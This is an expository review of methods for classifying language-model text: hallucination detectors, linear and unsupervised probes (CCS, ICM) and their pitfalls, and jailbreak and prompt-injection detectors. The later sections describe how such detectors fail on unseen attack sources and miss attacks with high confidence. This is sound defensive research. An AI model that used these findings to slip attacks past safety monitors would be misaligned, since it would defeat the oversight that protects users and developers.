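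This problem is probably small in Chauhan and colleagues' tests on short answers. Two people judged 400 of the answers without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with each other on 97.5% of the answers, and the labels matched one person's judgements on 98.8% and the other's on 96.2%. If 2.5% of labels were wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.85 would fall by less than 0.02. The study didn't check the labels for long answers in this way.

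Conclusions about unfamiliar data also depend on the labels. Stacey and colleagues' main results used a small model that checks whether an answer is consistent with the reference. When they scored answers with a language model instead, the middle-layer probe's leave-one-dataset-out result rose from 0.46 to 0.55 on short answers and from 0.03 to 0.14 on long ones. These results were still well below the probe's results on familiar data, but the drop looked less severe.

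### When training is worth its labels

Training is most clearly worthwhile for a team that already samples several answers per question and can label 100 to 200 of them from its own users. In Chauhan and colleagues' short-answer tests, training on the larger sets raised the average AUROC from 0.788 to 0.819. If a detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, this gain means it catches 50% of wrong answers instead of 44% while falsely flagging 10% of right ones. In a set of 10,000 answers with 2,000 wrong, it would find about 125 more mistakes with the same number of false alarms. A smaller labelled set would give only part of this gain.

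Those labels can also help set a threshold, which label-free scores need too. Chauhan and colleagues' best trained combinations gave well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given an 80% chance of being right were right about 80% of the time. But a threshold may not suit new data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that trained detectors tended to reproduce the error rate of their training set. A detector trained on data where 96% of answers contained hallucinations flagged too many answers when hallucinations were rarer. AUROC doesn't reveal this fault because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

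If sampling ten answers per question takes too much compute, a probe is the natural alternative, because it needs only one. It should be trained on labelled questions of the same kind that users will ask. When the questions are of a different kind and the answers are short, Stacey and colleagues' results suggest using the answer's own probability instead, which takes just as little compute and needs no labels. For long answers, neither method was much use on unfamiliar data, so a team would have to collect new labels or use a method that takes more compute.

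Labels improve a detector less when the model can supply a good substitute. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, asked a model to check statements step by step and trained a small classifier using the model's expressed confidence in place of labels. Training the same classifier on correct labels instead raised accuracy from 90.4% to 91.3% on a set of mostly simple factual statements, from 70.6% to 76.7% on chatbot answers to difficult questions, and from 68.4% to 77.8% on continuations of Wikipedia articles. The classifier trained on about 80% of each dataset, so the gain of less than one point on the simple statements took roughly 5,000 labels, while the nine-point gain on the Wikipedia continuations took about 2,900.

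## Trained probes, prompts and unsupervised probes

Srey, Wu and Luu used a model's expressed confidence in place of labels. Other researchers have looked for signs of truth in a model's activations without using correct answers or the model's stated opinion. They usually compare their methods with prompting, which needs no labels, and with a probe trained on correct labels.

### How a linear probe learns from labels

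As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, the activations. A linear probe usually turns these numbers into a probability by logistic regression, as the detectors of wrong answers did with their inputs:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a text's activations lie in that direction, the higher its score.

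Training adjusts w and b to make the following loss as small as possible over the labelled examples:

loss = −Σ [ℓ ln p + (1 − ℓ) ln(1 − p)]

where ℓ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A true statement adds 0.11 to the loss if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most.

A model produces one list of activations for each token in a text, so a probe's designer has to choose how to combine them. Some probes use only the last token, and others average over all the tokens. An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts.

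### Finding a direction without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version. This removes most of the difference between the two words, so that the remaining difference should mainly reflect which version is true. Finally, it trains a probe of the same form as before. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions, then

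loss = average of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answered 0.5 would also minimize it, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Swapping the probabilities, to 0.2 and 0.9, also gives a loss of 0.05, so the loss can't show which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on the test labels both ways and kept the higher result. They also describe a way to choose without labels in principle.

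CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for prompting the same models and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. More than half of CCS's four-point lead over prompting came from T5, where it led by 12.7 points. Its average lead on the other four models was just under two points.

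Burns and colleagues also helped prompting by shifting the threshold so that each prompt gave the two answers equally often. This suited their datasets because they had balanced the labels. Without the shift, prompting averaged only 62.8% accuracy.

When prompts began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of prompting a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Such prompts did not mislead most of the other models, so CCS had little to correct.

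Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth. The property could even be whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training would find it or that a linear probe could represent it.

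Unsupervised probes can learn the wrong property. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

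CCS's predictions were also similar to those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. This suggests that much of CCS's success comes from pairing opposite statements rather than from its loss function.

### Distracting features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on tasks where these problems seemed likely. All the tests used Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

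| Method | What it learns from | Correct labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Nothing | None |
| Few-shot prompt with random labels | Examples with made-up answers | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | The model's own earlier answers | None |
| CCS and PCA probes | Pairs of opposite statements | For the sign and the layer |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled comparisons of numbers | From the easy task, and for the layer |
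| Few-shot prompt with true labels (ceiling) | Correctly labelled examples | For the examples |
| Supervised probe (ceiling) | Correctly labelled examples | For training and the layer |

In the first set of tests, each method had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from two candidates. Canavan and colleagues then added a distracting feature to one candidate, chosen at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most scores by less than five points, and a different tense changed most by less than two. A feature therefore seems to do more damage if the model represents it more prominently.

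Some distractions were already in the data. One dataset contained political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method still gave answers that matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. The exception was a method that combined many PCA directions, but it didn't help in a similar test on offensive comments. Clear instructions in the prompt were therefore not enough to select the right feature.

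The second set of tests varied the balance of correct and wrong solutions in the training data. On maths, CCS and PCA did at least as well when trained on only wrong solutions as on a balanced set, but much worse when trained on only correct ones. The first result is surprising because when every solution is wrong, every "Yes" version is false and every "No" version is true. Subtracting the two averages should therefore remove information about truth along with the difference between the words.

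Results were also poor on a security task, where methods had to rank malicious sequences of ten computer commands above safe ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) partly blame distracting features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that detected length would have done little to separate them.

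The third set of tests mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. An ideal method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

with maths and opinions counted equally. This is 50% if the two kinds of item have identical scores overall. It is 100% if every opinion gets the average maths score. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapped prompting ended up treating all the liberal answers as correct, while some other methods had mainly learned to tell maths from politics.

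The unsupervised probes did this badly even though their sign and layer were chosen using labels. The sign was the one that maximised AUROC, and the layer was the one where CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems. This makes the poor results more convincing, because a user without labels would probably do worse still. The layer was not chosen to suit the easy-to-hard and supervised probes, which might have done better at a different one.

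### Training a model on its own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reported much better results with internal coherence maximisation (ICM). Instead of looking for a direction in the activations, ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together. If D is the set of labelled examples, its score is

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

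The sum is high if the model can predict each label yᵢ after seeing the others. The last term counts pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same maths problem. α controls the balance between the two terms. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time, resolving contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally ones that lower it, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

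The table gives the accuracy of Llama models that learned from different sets of labels, with CCS for comparison.

| Task | Human-made labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% (true labels) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% (true labels) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful reply | 65.5% (one annotator each) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
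| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% (true labels) | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

ICM came within about a point of true labels on three tasks. On the fourth, it beat labels from individual annotators when tested against the majority view of four people. The CCS scores use the best layer and sign for each task, so they include some help from labels.

Wen and colleagues tested whether wrong labels simply have little effect on the models by taking correct labels and randomly changing enough of them to match ICM's accuracy. Models prompted with these labels did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's, so ICM's mistakes seem less harmful than random ones.

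ICM did no better than chance on a task designed to be impossible for it. The model had to choose the better of two poems, and the correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess this preference, but labelled pairs would have contained that information. The same limitation would apply to the hate-speech dataset in which annotators used "Incitement to Violence" more broadly than its name suggests.

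*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, shows that part of ICM's apparent gain came from a weak baseline. The original prompts ended with a stray space, which made Llama models more likely to continue with a number than a word. On the gender task, untrained prompting scored about 65% in the original paper and about 75% in the follow-up, while prompting with many true labels went from about 80% to about 78%. The gap that an unsupervised method could close therefore shrank from about 15 points to about three. Different prompt wording may explain part of the change.

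Much simpler methods closed most of the remaining gap on the other three tasks. Examples with random labels, which show the model only what the task looks like, recovered 53–93% of the difference between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many true labels. Reusing the model's own answers as examples and removing contradictions recovered 83–100%.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that true labels had leaked into the misconceptions task. ICM's check for contradictions required answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their true labels matched. For example, when asked for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the answers "London", "Rome", "Moscow" and "Saint Petersburg" all had to get the same label, so a model that knew only that London is a capital could get all four right. The 90.9% score is therefore weak evidence that the method works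 without labels.

The follow-up team couldn't reproduce two of ICM's results with the published code. On the task of choosing replies, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have required true labels.

The comparison with human labels also depends on how many labels there are. Wen and colleagues trained reward models, which score an assistant's replies, using two versions of Anthropic's Claude. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs of replies, ICM beat training on 512 human labels by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 15.2% for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the human-labelled set also had 5,000 pairs, ICM was slightly ahead with Haiku and behind with Sonnet. Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, accuracy with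 true labels rose by about ten points, while their simple unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve. They didn't test ICM at that size.

### Probes against prompted and fine-tuned models

A trained probe might be able to replace a separate language model on tasks where people can supply good labels. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where the task was detecting conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using about 8,000 synthetic examples, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical reports and social media posts. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data.

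The best probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.92. They beat prompted and fine-tuned models with about a billion parameters, and a fine-tuned Gemma with 12 billion. A fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters and the largest prompted models did slightly better than the probes.

The exact gap to the prompted models is unclear, because the paper gives two different sets of averages for the same six datasets.

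| Language model | Probe on its activations | Prompted, main results | Prompted, later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.913 | – | 0.945 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.970 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is only 1.3 points better as a prompted judge than as a source of activations for a probe in the main results, but 5.4 points better in the later figures. For the smallest model in the table, which method is better also differs between the two sets of results.

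The probes looked weaker when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, each method would also raise about 99 false alarms.

The advantage of probes is that they need little compute. An attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter judge needs 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. But this assumes that the 70-billion-parameter model is already answering the user, so its activations require no extra compute. Running that model only for the probe, which reads layer 31 of 80, would take roughly 54 billion operations per token, over three times as many as the judge needs.

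Combining a probe with a fine-tuned model can keep most of the saving. When the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama was used only for the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, the AUROC was about the same as when it was used for every case.

Probes also did well with limited training data. They needed about as many examples as a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model to reach a given AUROC, and fewer than the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding 32 labelled examples of the kind used in testing improved the probes markedly, and adding more put them ahead of the best prompted model. This comparison favours the probes because the prompted model received none of these examples. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models didn't receive them either.

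All the methods had some tuning, but some had more than others. For each prompted model, McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompts and chose the one with the best average AUROC on development data. Four of the six datasets had such data, totalling 1,908 labelled conversations, so the "zero-shot" judges used many labels for tuning. The team used the same data to choose between six probe designs, and searched over training settings for each. The search was probably least thorough for the fine-tuned models. Changing one training setting for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma raised its AUROC on one dataset from below 0.7 to about 0.9, so its poor overall result may be weak evidence about fine-tuning.

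The comparison in Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) had a different imbalance. The researchers trained probes from many random starting points and used validation data to pick good ones, but kept a single prompt for the language-model judge. They tried eight other prompts and found no significant improvement, so a longer search might not have helped the judge much.

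GPT-4o's labels may also have favoured the trained methods, which could learn how GPT-4o applied the term "high-stakes", while a prompted judge had to rely on its own interpretation. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on about 87% of a sample, more often than they agreed with each other. McKenzie and colleagues also removed conversations that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, so all the methods would probably score lower in real use.

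### Sparse autoencoders and the strength of the baseline

A new kind of probe needs to be compared with ordinary probes as well as prompts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as living rooms or Italy. A probe that needs only a few such features might require fewer labels because it has less to learn.

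In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks. They selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. For baselines, they trained classifiers on the original activations using five standard methods and tried ten settings for each.

To avoid picking winners on the test set, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its test performance. They did this with and without sparse-autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, they selected such a probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also brought no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When some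 training labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts, the researchers compared the probes directly with ordinary logistic regression and again found no advantage.

Recognisable features may not carry over to new data. For example, a feature for "living room" identified the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 after translation into French.

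A weak baseline nearly led to a different conclusion. When sparse-autoencoder probes and the baselines both read only the last token, the probes won on 2.2% of tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues then followed an earlier study in using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and the probes' win rate rose to 19.6%, but the baseline still read only the last token. When they added a baseline attention probe that could read the whole text, the win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 tasks, so they are imprecise, but most of the apparent advantage came from letting only one side read the whole text.

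Kantamneni and colleagues accept that further work on sparse autoencoders might still produce better probes, but ask researchers to put equal effort into the baseline. Their results also don't rule out other uses for sparse autoencoders. On a grammar dataset with many doubtful labels, a single autoencoder feature classified the mislabelled sentences better than an ordinary probe did, though the two had similar accuracy overall.

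### Control baselines

A probe that far outperforms other methods may still not have detected the concept it is named after. Researchers can check this with simple controls, each of which tests a different explanation for the high score.

To test whether training achieved anything, a researcher can draw a probe's weights at random and score this random probe in the same way as the trained one. Farquhar and colleagues treated random probes as a floor for CCS, and Canavan and colleagues included them among their baselines. Random probes can beat chance because pairing opposite statements and subtracting the averages may already make truth easy to find. Choosing the sign with test labels also raises their accuracy. Random guesses on 400 balanced questions would average about 52% accuracy if the researcher could reverse them whenever they scored below 50%. A trained probe that only matches the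 random ones has learned nothing useful. One that beats them has learned something, but it could still be Alice's opinion.

The simplest control for superficial cues is to rank the texts by their number of words. If this gives nearly the same AUROC as the probe, the probe may be measuring length. Other superficial cues need their own checks. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop and people's with a space.

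A text-only classifier can pick up many such cues at once. McKenzie and colleagues trained one on word frequencies, using the same invented examples as their probes. It could classify 88.9% of those examples correctly, even after the team had removed texts with the most revealing words, so a high score on similar examples would have been weak evidence that the probes used more than vocabulary. On the six test datasets, the probes did far better than the classifier, so they must have used something more. Single words could still mislead them, and one probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery because it mentioned "emergency exit doors".

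To test whether activations contain anything a reader of the text couldn't find, researchers need to compare probes with a strong language model that reads the same text, either prompted or fine-tuned. A probe that beats word counts doesn't settle this question. The largest prompted models beat McKenzie and colleagues' probes unless the probes had extra examples.

A text-only control would also be useful for the security task that Canavan and colleagues used. In 58% of the safe command sequences, a weaker language model had written at least one command, but it had written none of the commands in the malicious sequences. A detector that recognised only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79, which is higher than the 0.75 that CCS reached with the smaller Llama on balanced data.

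## Trained classifiers and zero-shot judges in jailbreak detection

In Canavan and colleagues' security task, a detector could score well just by recognising which model had written the commands. Jailbreak detectors can have a similar problem because researchers usually combine many datasets to train them. Some datasets contain only attacks and others only ordinary prompts, so a detector can do well in tests by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, then fail on prompts from other sources.

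### The task and the detectors

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model comply with them anyway. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. It is indirect if it sits in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or the output of a software tool. A detector flags suspected attacks before the model acts on them. Test sets often also include harmful requests that use neither kind of attack, so one score may cover several tasks.

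Trained text classifiers, which learn from the words of labelled prompts, compete here with probes and prompted judges.

Another option is a distance score, which compares a new prompt's activations with the average activations of known malicious prompts and known harmless ones. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new prompt's list of activations, μ is the average for one class, and Σ measures how the activations vary together. Dividing by this variation makes differences count less in directions where prompts already vary a lot. These methods are supervised under the definitions used here, because the averages come from labelled prompts. Researchers often call such scores training-free because computing averages doesn't involve gradually adjusting weights.

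### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin trained a logistic-regression probe on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it in two ways. In five-fold cross-validation, with prompts from all the datasets mixed together, the probe's AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trained the probe on 17 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

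The difference between the two tests was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 8.4 for Llama, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

When the probe had not trained on other prompts from the same source, its accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others. On one mixed collection of attacks and ordinary prompts, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On another dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. A user with a new source of prompts can't tell in advance how large the drop will be.

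Part of the fall in AUROC may come from how Fomin combined the results. A dataset with only attacks has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the leave-one-out probes. The calculation therefore compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If the probes' scores are on different scales, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The scales probably did differ, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But ranking was also poor in places, with an AUROC of only 0.655 on BIPIA, a dataset of indirect injections.

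For the comparison across models, however, Fomin selected each model's layer by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which used labels from the datasets that were supposed to be unseen. On Llama, this accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on the layer. A user who had to choose a layer without those labels might see a larger gap than Fomin reported.

### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

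Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. For example, one harmless dataset consists of emails from Enron. A probe that learned to treat anything laid out like an office email as harmless would get nearly all of them right in cross-validation. When Fomin left the Enron emails out of training, the share of them that the probe wrongly flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

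To check whether activations contain enough information to identify a prompt's source dataset, Fomin trained a separate classifier to predict it. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the probe's inputs and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

Fomin then measured how much each autoencoder feature's weight depended on particular datasets. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, then

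retention of feature j = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.5 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.25. Fomin calls features with a retention of 0.5 or less shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cutoff. Llama's share is 28% at a cutoff of 0.5, but 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

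Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features changed AUROC by only 0.1 point, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered leave-one-dataset-out accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that signs of the dataset and signs of an attack partly overlap. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

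Leaving out a dataset can also remove a kind of attack from the training data. All the attempts to extract a password came from one source, so the probe tested on them had not been trained on any attack of that kind. The gap therefore reflects both unfamiliar sources and unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, come closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar attacks. They trained a BERT text classifier on all but one type of jailbreak and tested it on the missing type, while keeping other attacks and harmless prompts from the same collections in training. For each of the five types they tried, the AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00, about the same as the 0.997 for familiar types. Because these new types came from familiar sources, much of Fomin's gap may come from the change of source. That change can't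 explain all of it, because the kind of prompt also mattered in one of Fomin's tests. Accuracy on the two datasets of plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% when they were left out of training one at a time to 44.6% when both were left out at once.

### Matching the false-positive rate

A judge that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate, and both can change with its instructions. Fomin tested several sets of instructions for a Llama-3.1-8B judge on 10,054 texts, including indirect injections and harmless prompts.

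| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, basic prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, prompt that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe | 68.2% | 3.4% |

A paper that tested only one of these prompts could have made the judge look almost useless, or far better than the probe at catching attacks. The three-example prompt gives the fairest comparison because its false-positive rate nearly matches the probe's, and there the probe caught 22 percentage points more of the attacks. With that prompt the judge isn't zero-shot, since the three examples should count toward its label budget. The security-analyst prompt would be impractical because it flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

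Fomin also set the probe's threshold to match the false-positive rates of three other detectors on the full collection. Prompt Guard 2 is a small text classifier and Llama Guard is a larger safety model, both from Meta. The third detector is the judge with the basic prompt. Each pair of columns shares a false-positive rate, and the figures are the percentages of attacks caught.

| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at 0.4% | Llama Guard | Probe at 3.0% | Judge | Probe at 4.4% |
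|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 63.4 |
| Attacks in tool outputs | – | 24.3 | – | 87.9 | 21.5 | 94.5 |

The judge did much better than the probe on harmful requests, which any model trained to refuse them should recognise, but much worse on attacks hidden in other material. At the strictest setting, Prompt Guard 2 beat the probe on three of the four kinds of attack that it could process. However, Prompt Guard 2 might have been trained on some of these public datasets, whereas Fomin tested the probe on a dataset excluded from its training.

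The high score on tool outputs is weak evidence for the probe. All those prompts came from InjecAgent, a dataset with no harmless examples, so a probe that flagged every conversation involving tools would have scored 100%. The results also varied greatly between models. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, probes caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and none with the smallest Qwen.

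The resources were also very unequal. The probe trained on about 90,000 or more labelled prompts each time, while the judge had at most three and was a small model by current standards. Fomin limited the judge's answer to a few words, so a prompt that asked for reasoning first failed because the judge ran out of space before reaching a verdict on the attacks. However, Fomin picked the three-example prompt as the best practical one after seeing the results, which gave the judge some benefit from tuning. The comparison shows that a probe with many labels can beat a small judge on indirect injections, but not how either would do with the other's resources.

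If a judge model's word probabilities are available, a developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it, as with a probe. Fomin's argument that a judge can't have an adjustable threshold therefore holds only for judges that return a verdict and no probabilities.

### When attacks are rare

Nearly half the prompts in Fomin's collection are malicious, but the share in ordinary use may be tiny. Let π be the share of prompts that are malicious, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

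share of alarms that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If one prompt in 1,000 is malicious, a detector with the probe's 68.2% true-positive rate and a 3.5% false-positive rate will catch about 68 of the 100 malicious prompts in a set of 100,000. It will also flag about 3,500 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so only about 2% of its alarms will be correct. With the judge's 46.0% true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, 1.3% of alarms would be correct. If one prompt in ten were malicious, 68% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

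If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the detector could flag only about one harmless prompt in 1,500 for half its alarms to be correct. AUROC gives little information about performance at such low false-positive rates. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear probe, trained on 1,600 labelled prompts, with other detectors that use a model's internals. One was MTK, which judges a prompt by how its activations rank among those of labelled reference prompts. On Llama-3, MTK had the higher AUROC, 0.962 against the probe's 0.938. But with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across 12 families, and MTK caught 17.4%, so the probe would be the better choice for anyone who needs few false alarms.

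The choice of labelled examples also affected the results. For Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling one family of attacks MTK had missed. At a 5% false-positive rate, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Two teams using the same method and number of labels could therefore report very different results.

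Thresholds can fail on new data too. Tehabsim and colleagues set them for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 harmless prompts from a tidy, purpose-written dataset. The probe then flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model. Resetting the thresholds with real prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the probe's average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. The probe needed harmless prompts from its actual users as well as training labels.

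Some evaluations avoid this problem by choosing a separate threshold for each test dataset, but this uses labels that a real user wouldn't have. *Gate AI* (2026) instead applies one threshold to 16 public benchmarks and sets it so that it flags at most 1% of harmless prompts overall.

### Confident mistakes on new attacks

A detector that is unsure about an unfamiliar attack could pass it to a stronger model or a person. McKenzie and colleagues combine a probe with a larger model in this way. This approach fails if the detector is confident that the attack is harmless.

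In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained cheap classifiers, mainly on word frequencies. On familiar sources, the best of these came within one point of a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model in F1, at about a fifth of the cost. On five sources left out of training, every cheap classifier had an F1 below 0.43, and 72% of the attacks got a confident "harmless" score. Since 97% of the prompts in this test were malicious, flagging everything would have given an F1 of about 0.98. The test was harsh, however, because at least two of the five sources contain plain harmful requests, while much of the training data consisted of jailbreaks.

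Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, looked at three released detectors, ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Each kept a single threshold, set for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, while the attacks changed. If p is the probability of an attack according to the detector, then

severity = the average of 1 − p over the attacks that the detector missed

The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but severity was always between 0.99 and 1.00. The threshold may partly explain why severity varied so little. A missed attack always scores below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.01 would guarantee a severity of at least 0.99.

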